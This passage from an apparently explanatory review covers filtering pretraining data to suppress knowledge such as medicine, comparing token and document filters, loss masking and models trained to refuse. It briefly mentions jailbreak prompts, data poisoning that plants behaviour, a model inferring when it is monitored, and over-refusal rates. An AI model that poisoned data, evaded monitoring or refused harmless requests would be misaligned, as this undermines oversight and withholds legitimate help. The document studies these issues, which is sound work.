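| The same pair design, with half of its pretraining text from medical papers | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair, 113 million parameters each | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Final pair, 224 million parameters each | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The two-directional design produced the biggest gain on web text, raising the test score from 0.834 to 0.880. Pretraining the pair on medical papers helped slightly on the validation set but not on the web pages.

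Rathi and Radford conclude that small models built for the task can beat large general ones. The 61-million-parameter pair supports this well, since it scores much higher than ModernBERT-large with less than a third of the parameters. The final pair is a weaker example because its two models together have about 448 million parameters, slightly more than ModernBERT-large. By the same rule of thumb, running the final pair on a corpus takes about 8% of the compute needed to train the 1.8-billion-parameter model.

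ModernBERT-large's score of 0.812 also seems to come from a probe alone. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the same model for their filter. Fine-tuning usually improves a classifier, so the model could probably score higher on this task.

All these scores measure agreement with the SAE's labels, which contain mistakes. A probe that correctly labelled the opening words of a medical passage would lose points wherever the SAE missed them, so the true F1 could be higher or lower than 0.894. The paper also reports an 11% error rate for the classifier. If that figure comes from the same test set, about half of the test tokens were medical, and the usual caution about balanced test sets applies.

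### How much the features added

Rathi and Radford tested whether token-level labels were necessary. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole documents or single sentences, gave every token the label of its document or sentence, and trained probes on those labels. On the SAE-labelled test set, these probes did only slightly worse than one trained on the SAE's own labels. The models they later pretrained on text filtered with the coarser labels also did only marginally worse, although the gap grew with scale.

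A probe can learn to pick out medical words even when every word in its training data is given its document's label. This is likely because words such as "the" appear in both medical and non-medical documents, so classifying them as medical does little to reduce the probe's error, whereas "catheter" appears mostly in medical ones. Over millions of tokens, this difference becomes clear even though many of the labels are wrong.

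The test also favoured the SAE-trained probe, because the same method had produced both its training labels and the test labels. The real advantage of the SAE labels could therefore be smaller than reported. They seem modestly better, and a developer without suitable features could get most of the benefit by asking a language model to label sentences. Rathi and Radford expect that labelling with a language model may be necessary for harder subjects, where an SAE trained on a small model might not have enough relevant features.

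For comparison with filters that remove whole documents, they also trained a probe to classify documents, using Claude Sonnet 4's labels. It reached an F1 of 0.941 on its test. Deciding whether a document is about medicine is easier than deciding which of its words are, so this score doesn't mean that document filtering is more accurate.

### How reliable the descriptions are

The labelling method depends on the features' short descriptions, because Claude Sonnet 4 read them to choose the medical features. To describe a feature, researchers usually give a language model the passages that activate the feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. This can fail if the passages have little in common or if the language model identifies the wrong pattern.

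Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, hand-checked 200 randomly chosen features from an SAE trained on Gemma 3 27B, a newer and larger model than the one Rathi and Radford used. For 155 of them (77.5%), the passages that activated the feature most strongly showed no coherent pattern. For the other 45, the published description was accurate in 23 cases (11.5% of the sample) and inaccurate in 22.

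This result is a reason not to trust every description, but it doesn't mean that 88.5% of Rathi and Radford's medical features were useless. Their SAE had about 16,000 features and the newer one had about 262,000, many of which may be rare or hard to interpret. Meng and colleagues also took a random sample, while Rathi and Radford had discarded every feature whose description scored below 0.9.

This kind of screening seems to help. Meng and colleagues needed good descriptions to train a model that describes features, so they had a language model score each description for coherence, specificity and fit with the evidence. They then read 50 of the pairs that passed and found them generally sound. Rathi and Radford don't report a similar manual check of their 600 features, so the error rate among those is unknown.

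Requiring two strong features prevents many of the wrong labels that would come from features described as medical that also fire on other subjects. It can't make up for a medical feature with a vague or wrong description, because that feature never enters the list. The medical terms that feature responds to may still get labels from other features, or from the probe if it generalises well. Glarou and Jaggi, who also used a probe to label medical tokens, suspect that noise in their labels partly explains why one token-level method resisted fine-tuning less well than its document-level counterpart.

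Descriptions written for safety research are also imprecise. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) described 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terrorism in a small Qwen model. To test each description, they had a language model use it to predict where the feature would fire, then correlated the predictions with the real activations. A perfect description would score 1. The average was between 0.29 and 0.38, depending on the SAE.

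The scores also depended on which model wrote the descriptions. In one comparison, descriptions from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33 and those from QwQ-32B averaged 0.19. A developer who chose features by description could end up with a different list just by changing the model that wrote the descriptions.

Whether an SAE has suitable features at all depends on its design. Weng and colleagues found 1,160 safety features in one layer of a model with an SAE that allowed 200 active features per token, but none in the same layer with an SAE that allowed 2,000. Testing many designs is expensive because someone has to describe the features in each. The researchers cut the cost of scoring descriptions by 55% by having the language model make predictions for segments of text instead of single tokens.

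### Choosing features by when they fire

A developer can choose features by how they fire on labelled text, without relying on descriptions of what the features represent. A feature that fires on many medical documents and few others may be useful for finding medical text, even if nobody can say exactly what it represents.

*Qwen-Scope* used this approach to detect toxic language. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean examples and found the features whose firing rates differed most between the two sets. They classified a new example as toxic if any of a few chosen features fired anywhere in it. This required no further training, and the best F1 for English was above 0.90.

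A tenth of the labelled toxic examples was enough to find features that were nearly as good. Features chosen using English text worked fairly well in Russian and French, less well in Chinese and Arabic, and worst in Amharic. A filter that relied on these features would probably miss more text in languages distant from English.

This test was easier than filtering a corpus. Half of the examples were toxic, a higher share than on the web. The rule flags an example after one weak activation at any position, which is a problem for long documents. The Qwen team was detecting a style of language, whereas a knowledge filter has to distinguish a subject from closely related ones.

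Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared the two ways of choosing features. They wanted a small fine-tuning dataset that would teach a model to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. To find safety-related features, they gave each one a score:

score = log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₂ / (1 − p₂))

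Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of safety prompts and general prompts on which the feature fires. A feature that fires on 2% of safety prompts and 0.1% of general ones scores about 3.0. One that fires on 52% and 50% scores only 0.08, although the gap in percentage points is almost the same. The logarithms let a rare feature score highly if it is specific to safety prompts.

The researchers then picked prompts one at a time, choosing whichever added the most new safety features per word. Dividing by word count keeps long prompts from being chosen just because they activate more features.

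For a second version of the dataset, the researchers ignored the scores and had a language model read the descriptions of 129,130 features. It marked 11,470 as safety-related, and they used those to choose the prompts. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on each version and gave each resulting model a combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The Llama model scored 82.3 with the frequency-based features and 74.4 with the description-based ones, while the Qwen model scored 87.1 and 85.9.

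Both versions taught the models to refuse harmful requests about equally well, so almost all of the difference came from refusals of harmless requests. Choosing features by their descriptions seems to have worked well enough for finding plainly harmful text, but less well for choosing examples near the boundary. A pretraining filter faces a similar problem with harmless biology, and Rathi and Radford chose their features by description. The parallel is only suggestive, because the experiment measured how fine-tuned models behaved, not how accurately either set of features labelled text.

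Choosing features by how often they fire can also select features that are more common in the labelled examples for reasons unrelated to the subject. The safety prompts in this study often asked the model to play an academic, so the selected features included one for roles in universities. Using papers about medicine as examples could similarly select features for citations and statistics.

### Selecting and writing safety data

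Choosing fine-tuning data has become one of the main practical uses of SAE features in 2026. Li, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on their complete dataset of 2,400 examples. On their combined score, these models beat the same models fine-tuned on a dataset of 262,000 examples, by about three points for Llama and seven for Qwen.

Those results don't isolate the effect of the features, because the researchers also had language models rewrite half of the examples to make them harder. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to isolating it, they fine-tuned the same model on several sets of 1,200 existing prompts, each set chosen by a different rule. The model trained on the feature-selected set gave the fewest unsafe answers on five of six tests. On one set of jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's refusals, it gave unsafe answers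 10% of the time, compared with 20% after random selection.

The Qwen team used features to write new examples. They looked for safety-related features that never fired on a sample of existing data, had a language model write prompts from the descriptions of those features, and kept a prompt only if it activated the intended feature. This check catches some wrong descriptions, because a prompt written from one is less likely to activate the feature.

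They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 existing safety examples and 4,000 of the new ones, and its accuracy on a safety test was 77.75%. Accuracy was 71.75% when the model was trained on 8,000 existing examples, and 72% when the new examples were general safety prompts written without using features.

The improvement came entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. The model trained with feature-based examples refused 20.5% of them, while the one trained only on existing data refused 34.5%. But the model trained with feature-based examples complied with slightly more harmful requests, 24% compared with 22%.

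These methods select a few thousand fine-tuning examples for a model that already knows the subject, so leaving out a useful prompt does little harm. A pretraining filter has to search billions of tokens, and any text it misses can teach the model the knowledge the developer wanted to keep out. Good results in selecting fine-tuning data therefore don't show that the same features would make a good pretraining filter.

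### Using the model that is being trained

All the features described so far come from an existing model, and the developer uses them to prepare text for a different one. Rathi and Radford suggest that the internal activations of the model being trained might work better. Their classifier detects text that contains medical knowledge, but the developer wants to remove text that improves the model's medical ability. A statistics textbook might help a model to interpret clinical trials without mentioning medicine, while a medical document might only repeat what the model has already learned.

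They also point to recent work on deployed models, where safeguards that used internal activations did better than ones that used only the prompts and answers. Nobody knows whether that advantage would carry over to pretraining, where the activations keep changing. At the start, they contain almost no useful information about medicine, and a model kept from learning medicine may never develop detailed medical features.

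Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that a model's activations also depend on when it first encounters safety data. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models and began adding safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it or after 60%. The data included rewritten harmful text, refusal examples and, in some runs, warning tags. Linear probes fitted to each model's final layer separated safe from harmful web text better when the safety data had been introduced earlier, especially when it included tags.

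Sam and colleagues used the probes only to study the finished models, not to filter data. Still, their results suggest that a filter based on the model being trained would depend on the data that model had already seen. The same passage might get different scores in two training runs, or at two points in the same run, whereas features from a fixed model would give it the same score each time.

Influence functions are one proposed way to measure directly what the developer cares about. They estimate how a model's loss on a test question would change if one training example had counted slightly more:

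influence = −g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(train)

Each g is a gradient, a list of how much the loss on that example would change if each of the model's weights increased slightly. H is a table of how the gradient of the whole training loss changes as the weights change. If the weight changes that help the model predict the training example also help it with the test question, the result is negative, meaning that training on the example lowers the loss on the question. A filter could remove the text that most lowers the loss on medical questions.

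Labelling text with a model's internal features could catch useful text that contains no obvious medical knowledge, and it can work on single tokens. Rathi and Radford cite a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, who found that influence can vary substantially between tokens in the same document.

The compute required would be a serious obstacle to filtering by influence. H is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so researchers have to approximate it. Computing the gradient for a piece of text takes about three times as much compute as running the model on it. The calculation also requires a model that has already learned something about the subject, so the developer would first have to train one on unfiltered text. Rathi and Radford propose filtering by influence as future work and did not test it. They also mention methods that avoid filtering, such as gradient routing,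 which is meant to confine a subject to one part of the network during training.

### Biothreat text

As of early December 2026, no public study appears to have used SAE features to filter biothreat text and then pretrained a model on the filtered data, though companies may have tested this privately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review of how interpretability research can help with AI safety, discusses data filtering and cites a multi-stage biothreat filter, apparently the keyword and classifier system from O'Brien and colleagues.

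The closest published work concerns DNA sequences. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) describes attempts to use the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, to flag genomes of biosecurity interest. A linear probe for antimicrobial resistance reached an F1 of 0.82. The researchers also found SAE features that seemed to respond to relevant sequences, but they chose and examined them on the same data. They call the links descriptive, and the features would need testing on new sequences before anyone could rely on them for screening.

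Some language models have features that look relevant. In a public SAE for Llama 3.1 8B, Li, Yu and colleagues found a feature described as "Biological weapons and related events", which was among their highest-scoring safety features. The wording suggests that it may respond to news and history as much as to technical biology. A filter based on it could therefore remove news and history, which are mostly harmless, and miss hazardous technical biology that never mentions weapons.

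A narrow subject also leaves less room for error in the labelling method. Medicine had 600 features, enough to require two of them to agree on each token. A small, specialised part of biology might have only a few, some with wrong descriptions. In that case, Rathi and Radford's coarser labels might be more practical. A language model produces those labels by reading the text directly, so they need no features, but they have been tested only on medicine.

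## Removing tokens instead of whole documents

Filters that keep or delete whole documents work badly on documents that mix harmless text with text the filter should remove. Rathi and Radford measured how common such documents are by running their token classifier on educational web pages. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. In another 37%, more than a tenth of the tokens were medical, and the remaining 40% or so contained some medical tokens, but at most a tenth. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Deleting the flagged documents would therefore discard as much harmless text as medical text, and would leave the small medical passages in other documents in the corpus.

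Some of those small passages are probably labelling mistakes. The classifier is imperfect, and one wrong label is enough to move a long document out of the 23%. Stray errors have less effect on the estimate that half of the flagged text is harmless.

### Loss masking and removal

With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens during training, but their losses don't count when the training algorithm adjusts the weights:

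loss = −Σ (1 − mᵢ) log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, p is the probability the model assigns it, and mᵢ is 1 for a medical token and 0 for any other. Each medical token's term is multiplied by zero, so it adds nothing to the sum.

In the sentence "The nurse paused to insert the catheter before lunch", the words "insert the catheter" might be labelled as medical. Under loss masking, the model isn't trained to predict those three words, but it still reads them when it learns to predict "before lunch". Removal, the other form of token filtering, replaces each of the three words with the same placeholder and also ignores the loss on the placeholders, so the model has to predict "before lunch" without seeing the original words.

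Loss masking keeps the context intact, but the model still reads the masked tokens and may learn something about them. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that every token is both a target to predict and context for later predictions. Masking removes only the token's role as a target.

To test how much a token matters as input to later predictions, they replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a corpus with wrong words that fitted the preceding text. Masking the loss at those positions repaired none of the damage in either of the two models they trained. Marking the same positions as unreliable in the model's input repaired about 40% of it. The experiment shows that a masked token can still affect training through the predictions that follow it. It doesn't measure how much medicine a masked model would learn, because the errors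 were random and in ordinary text.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) use this effect deliberately in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on short texts about invented authors and masked only the authors' names. The model then produced a name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary fine-tuning. It still learned to connect the names with facts, and answered 21% of questions about the authors fully correctly, compared with 28% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.5% before fine-tuning.

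A medical filter would mask most of the facts as well as the names, so it should leave much less for a model to learn from. The model can still learn to predict the unmasked text around medical passages from the medical words it reads.

Removal prevents this for every token the classifier catches, but it damages the context for the harmless text nearby. In both methods, the filtered tokens also take up space in the training data without giving the model anything to predict.

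### Token filters against document filters

Rathi and Radford pretrained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They used educational web pages because even their largest models did poorly on medical tests after training on ordinary web text.

Any filter can preserve more biology knowledge by removing less data, so a fair comparison requires models that have lost the same amount of medical skill. The researchers therefore varied each classifier's threshold to remove between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a 521-million-parameter model at each setting. At the same medical loss, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology papers than the document-filtered ones, which suggests that token filtering can suppress medicine equally well while keeping more biology.

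Glarou and Jaggi also trained models with both kinds of filter, and their token filter removed the tokens it flagged. The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters, where each filter removed 20% of tokens. Each number is the change in loss from an unfiltered model. For the first three rows, they measured loss on the text of correct exam answers.

| Test | Document filtering | Token removal |
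|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | +1.27 | +3.04 |
| Biology answers | +0.44 | +1.01 |
| General answers | +0.03 | +0.12 |
| Non-medical web text | −0.02 | +0.06 |

Token removal suppressed medicine much more, but it also did more than twice the damage to biology. Under both filters, the loss on medical answers rose about three times as much as the loss on biology answers. The results therefore don't confirm that token filtering harms biology less for the same suppression of medicine, but they don't contradict it either, because Glarou and Jaggi tested only one strength of document filter in this comparison. A document filter strong enough to match token removal's +3.04 on medical loss would have to delete many more mixed documents, and the damage to biology might grow faster than the suppression of medicine.

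The last row suggests that document filtering has a small advantage. The document-filtered model predicted non-medical web text slightly better than the unfiltered model did, probably because more of that text replaced the deleted documents. In the token-filtered model's training, placeholders filled a fifth of the positions.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express a filter's effect as a compute slowdown, which is how many times less training compute an unfiltered model would need to match the filtered model on the forget domain. They plotted the unfiltered models' medical loss against their training compute, using logarithmic scales, and joined the points with straight lines. For each filtered model, they then found the compute at which an unfiltered model would have the same medical loss:

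slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with token removal and around 30-fold with document filtering. Both filters became more effective as the models grew, because extra compute reduced medical loss more slowly in filtered models than in unfiltered ones.

When parameters and training text grow in proportion, compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a slowdown of 30 means that the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to be extrapolated beyond the measured models, which makes it less certain than the figure for document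 filtering.

The two slowdowns also look further apart than the losses behind them. If loss falls with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, then

slowdown = (filtered model's loss / unfiltered model's loss)^(1/α)

where both models use the same compute and α is the steepness of the line. For language models α is small, so a modest rise in loss becomes an enormous slowdown. If α were 0.05, for example, a loss 19% above the unfiltered model's would give a slowdown of about 30, and a loss 56% above it would give about 7,000. The second slowdown is more than 200 times the first, but the extra loss is only about three times as large.

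Loss can also exaggerate the damage to practical ability. A model that has never had to predict a medical term will give it a low probability wherever it appears, even if the model could pick the right answer from a list. Rathi and Radford also kept only the tokens in their medical test articles that their feature-based method labeled as medical, so the test concentrates on the kind of token the filter was built to remove.

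The slowdown applies to training from scratch, so it also doesn't measure how much training it would take to restore the knowledge. Someone who wanted a medical model could fine-tune the filtered one on medical text instead.

Rathi and Radford found that delaying loss masking by 40% of training made it about ten times less effective, measured by compute slowdown, in models of up to 521 million parameters. They warn that the trend with size could reverse, since a much larger model might learn the subject from the few examples a filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

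### Exam questions and written answers

The difference between the filters was much smaller on exams. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions and tested them on Indian medical entrance exams and US licensing questions. Models from both kinds of filtering scored near chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the licensing questions and on the medical part of MMLU, but nowhere near 200 times worse. Scores this close to chance can't distinguish a model that has lost most of its medical knowledge from one that has lost nearly all of it.

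Token filtering slightly lowered biology exam scores and had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities. Results were similar on a cloze version of the exams.

To test free responses, they trained the same models to chat and asked them health questions that people often search for. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer was correct, relevant and in fluent English. The paper reports two different results for token filtering. In the main text, answers were correct 10 times less often than the unfiltered model's, and relevant or fluent 4 times less often. In a figure caption, the reductions are up to 20 times for correctness and 3 times for the other two. Document filtering had a milder effect.

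The judge could count a true response as correct even if it didn't answer the question, so the drop in useful answers could differ from either figure. Filtering made answers to general instructions only very slightly worse, though that result comes from a single training run.

In one of the published examples, the models were asked how to tell a cold from COVID. The unfiltered model described symptoms such as a sore throat and a runny nose. All three filtered models wrote about temperature, apparently because they had learned the everyday meaning of "cold" much better than the medical one. When asked how to treat a blood clot in an artery, the document-filtered model still suggested blood thinners, although it also listed blood pressure monitoring as a kind of physical therapy. The model trained with loss masking called the clot an infection, and the one trained with removal gave a circular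 answer about blood pressure.

These models usually produced something that looked like an answer, without indicating that they lacked the knowledge. Some of the false answers were fluent enough to mislead a reader who knew no medicine. A developer who releases a filtered model will therefore probably want to train it to decline questions on the missing subject.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

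A model has to recognise a subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford fitted a linear probe to each model's activations to test whether the activations still separated medical tokens from other tokens. The probes on filtered models did only slightly worse than the probe on the unfiltered model, and the gap closed as the models grew.

They then fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to answer health questions with a one-sentence refusal and ordinary instructions with a normal reply. On new health questions, the model trained with token removal refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary instructions notably more often. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary instructions almost as often as health questions.

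Each result is an average over three rounds of refusal training. But the training was fairly weak, since a refusal rate twice as high as the unfiltered model's is possible only if the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions. The document-filtered model's failure also depended on the form of the refusal. When the researchers trained the models to produce a single refusal token instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary instructions and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on health questions.

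Rathi and Radford suggest that token removal helps because medical words remain unfamiliar to the model. During refusal training, the model can learn to refuse whenever a question contains words it was never trained on, which is easier than learning what makes a question medical. The document-filtered model has seen many medical words in the documents its filter kept, so unfamiliarity is a less reliable signal.

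A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers fitted probes to 61-million-parameter models to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. The probes did much worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered or document-filtered ones, but they separated medical papers from non-medical ones about equally well on all of them. A token-filtered model can apparently detect that a question belongs to the missing subject, but not which part of the subject it concerns.

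That is enough for a model that should refuse every medical question. It may not be enough for biology, where a developer might want a model to refuse hazardous questions about a virus but answer harmless ones. The ordinary instructions in Rathi and Radford's test had nothing to do with health, so the test didn't cover this harder distinction.

The results of Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, favour keeping the hazardous knowledge. They put a special marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining of existing models, then fine-tuned the models to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and refuse the same questions when it was absent. Users of the finished model would never see the marker. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way refused 33 of 166 virology questions from MMLU, which are harmless but close to the hazardous subject. It refused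 97 of them when trained on the refusals without the hazardous answers.

They also varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30% to 100%. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while still answering harmless ones, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54. The experiment is only indirect evidence about filtering, because it taught models wrong answers instead of keeping the subject out of pretraining. The method also suits only companies that keep their weights private, because the hazardous knowledge remains in the model.

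### Knowledge and tendencies

Research on toxic language has long suggested that filtering can make a model harder to control. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic language but were the worst at identifying it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect by adding toxic text. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language, up to a quarter of the total. Linear probes detected toxicity slightly but reliably better in the model trained with the most 4chan text than in the one trained with none. Without intervention, the added posts made the models more toxic. But when the researchers shifted the models' activations away from toxicity while they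 generated text, models trained with some toxic text became less toxic than those trained without it. The benefit held only up to a point, and the researchers don't recommend using as much as a quarter toxic text.

Wang and colleagues found that loss masking could provide some of this benefit without the usual drawback. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on data that included toxic Reddit posts. With the loss masked on toxic sentences, the model's activations separated toxic comments from harmless ones better than after ordinary training on the same posts, and the model wrote much less toxic text. Training only on the non-toxic sentences didn't improve its recognition of toxicity. A model still sees masked text as context and can learn from it. This lets some knowledge through when the goal is to remove medicine, but it helps here because the developer wants the model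 to recognise toxic text without writing it.

Rathi and Radford don't think the toxicity results contradict their own. Most of the words in toxic documents also appear in other documents, so a model trained without toxic documents has to distinguish between uses of familiar words. Removing medical tokens leaves the words themselves unfamiliar, and the model can rely on that.

O'Brien and colleagues draw a broader distinction between what a model knows and how it tends to behave. They note that filtering seems to give lasting protection against unwanted scientific knowledge but not against toxicity or attempts to comply with harmful requests. They hypothesize that filtering can build a robust safeguard when the aim is to suppress knowledge. A model may need to have learned what a harmful behaviour looks like in order to resist it, as Maini and colleagues had suggested in work on safer pretraining.

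A model can't give a specific technical fact that it never learned and can't work out. But an insult requires only common words, and training a model to be helpful encourages it to comply with requests of all kinds. Removing examples of a bad tendency therefore leaves the model with most of what it needs to show that tendency, but no examples of what to avoid.

*Alignment Pretraining* offers some support for the distinction between knowledge and tendencies, based on a different kind of tendency. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well improved the models' alignment more than only filtering out discussion of misaligned AI. The paper still suggests filtering some technical information, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which a model could use to work out when someone is watching. This fits the distinction because such information is knowledge. Rathi and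 Radford are more optimistic about filtering for tendencies and expect their results to extend to text that might encourage misaligned behaviour, but they haven't tested this.

None of these studies used the same filter on both a subject and a tendency in otherwise identical models. Differences in model size, training text and tests could therefore explain part of the contrast. Some abilities don't fit neatly into either category. Attacking computer systems, for example, requires specialist knowledge, but also general programming skill and many of the same facts that defenders use. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones.

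## What gets through: missed text and adjacent subjects

A model may still learn about a subject after most of the text about it has been deleted. Every filter misses some relevant text, either passages that the classifier scores too low or phrases inside documents about something else. A model can also learn from text that never mentions the subject but teaches facts and methods that apply to it. A better classifier would catch more of the missed text, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning through adjacent subjects.

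### How much harm missed text does

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of labelling errors by flipping a random share of the labels from their best token classifier, so that the filter kept some medical tokens and discarded some harmless ones. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each noise level and calculated the compute slowdown.

The classifier already disagreed with the SAE-based labels on 11% of tokens, so the total error rate depends on both its accuracy and the flips:

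error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

Here a is the classifier's accuracy, 0.89, and r is the share of labels flipped. The last term accounts for wrong labels that become right when flipped. Flipping 10% of the labels gives 1 − 0.801 − 0.011 = 0.188, an error rate of about 19%.

A few extra labeling errors made the filter much less effective when the labels were good, but further errors did little more harm when the labels were already bad. Rathi and Radford describe the relationship as a power law, so each doubling of the error rate, whether from 11% to 22% or from 22% to 44%, would divide the slowdown by about the same factor.

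The amount of missed text helps explain this pattern. If the classifier's mistakes are equally common on medical and harmless tokens, flipping the first 10% of labels increases the medical text that gets through by about 70%. Flipping another 10% increases it by only about 40%. At an error rate of 50%, the labels are random and the filter provides no benefit.

Random errors may do more harm than a classifier's own mistakes. A classifier is most likely to miss borderline words, which probably teach a model little medicine, but a random flip is just as likely to let through a plainly medical one. But a classifier might also leave an entire branch of a subject in the corpus, whereas random flips leave gaps in every passage. The experiment doesn't show which difference matters more.

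Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested what happens when a filter misses whole documents. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. They had machine-translated the stories into Spanish themselves, so they knew the language of every story and could set exactly how much Spanish the filter missed. The model's loss on Spanish dropped quickly when even a small share got through.

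By the paper's figures, 1% of the Spanish stories is still about seven million tokens, which is plenty for learning the vocabulary of a children's story. A rare technical subject might have far less text in total, so missing the same percentage would leave less to learn from. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that small leaks can matter than of how large a leak a biology filter could tolerate.

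Shilov and colleagues also argue that larger models will need more accurate filters. They cite work on data poisoning by Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of harmful training examples an attacker must plant to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models and corpora grew. If the same were true of learning a subject, a developer who made a corpus ten times larger would have to keep the amount of missed text the same, which would mean raising a filter's recall from, for example, 98% to 99.8%.

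The comparison with poisoning is loose, because an attacker writes each planted example to teach one specific behaviour, while the text a filter misses is ordinary writing that covers many facts.

Some filters can recover from poor labels. Rathi and Radford trained weak classifiers on a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label new text, and trained stronger classifiers on those labels. The stronger token classifier did better than the weak one, but the stronger document classifier consistently did worse, perhaps because each document supplies only one label, which leaves fewer labels over which mistakes can cancel out. This gives developers who can't get good labels another reason to filter tokens rather than documents. Shilov and colleagues instead propose a training method that tolerates partial labels.

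### What a lower threshold costs

A developer can make up for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold, so that the filter removes anything even slightly suspicious. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tokens are medical, and that a filter catches 85 of them and wrongly flags 15 harmless ones. With a lower threshold, it might catch 99 and wrongly flag 300. The medical text left in the corpus would fall from 15 tokens to 1, while the harmless text would fall from 885 to 600, which is still two-thirds of the original harmless text.

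Rathi and Radford tested this by training models of up to 521 million parameters with loss masking at several thresholds. As the models grew, the more aggressive filters brought them closer to the ideal of high loss on medicine and low loss elsewhere. The researchers attribute this to a large enough model's ability to learn the retained subjects from whatever text remains. They conclude that even a bad classifier can make an effective filter if the developer has enough compute.

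That condition matters because the aggressive filters also raised the loss on non-medical text. A developer would have to train a larger model to recover the lost ability, and would need enough harmless text to train it on. Rathi and Radford note that precision matters more when text is scarce.

Lowering the filter's threshold mostly removes text that resembles the forget domain, so the losses appear first in the closest retained subjects, as they did in chemistry and biology in Anthropic's experiments. Chen and colleagues call it an open question how far a filter can single out harmful information when scientific knowledge has both good and bad uses.

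### Fragments inside harmless documents

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, learned some French even though its developers had removed non-English pages from its training data. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly as much text as 20 novels. Some of it was in English pages that quoted a sentence or two of French.

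The researchers tested the model's French by giving it several English sentences paired with French translations, followed by a new English sentence, which it tried to translate. Rathi and Radford cite this result as a reason to filter tokens instead of documents. A document filter will keep an English page that quotes one French sentence, because the page as a whole is in English.

The GPT-2 result was accidental. Nobody trained a second GPT-2 without the quoted phrases, so it's impossible to say how much of the model's French came from them. French may also be unusually easy to learn from fragments, because the same common words recur and many of them resemble English ones. A rare technical fact, by contrast, might appear in only one fragment.

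Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on a related question in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They pretrained 1.35-billion-parameter models on English and either French, German or Spanish. For some models, they removed every document they identified as mixing the two languages, about 2% of the corpus. They measured translation with BLEU, which scores how closely a translation matches reference translations.

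| Training data | Average BLEU |
|---|---|
| Everything | 22.3 |
| No mixed-language documents | 9.8 |
| As above, with side-by-side translations put back | 20.2 |
| As above, with other related mixtures put back | 12.4 |

Removing mixed-language documents, which made up 2% of the corpus, cut the translation score by 56%. Scores for answering questions across languages fell by about 10% on average, and scores for understanding and reasoning changed by at most 4%. Side-by-side translations were 14% of the mixed-language documents, or about 0.3% of the corpus, but putting them back restored most of the lost translation ability. A filter that missed only those translations would have done little to reduce translation ability, even with 86% recall on mixed-language documents.

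The last row of the table gives some reason to doubt that scattered phrases teach a model much. Documents that mixed languages without translating between them were far more common than translations, yet they raised the score by only 2.6 points. GPT-2 may have learned more from French phrases paired with English translations than from French phrases alone.

The models trained without mixed documents could still translate a little. Some mixed text may have escaped the filter, because the formula Shao and colleagues used in its first stage passes a document without further review if less than about 2% of its text is in the second language. The models may also have learned part of the skill, matching words across languages, from separate texts in each language.

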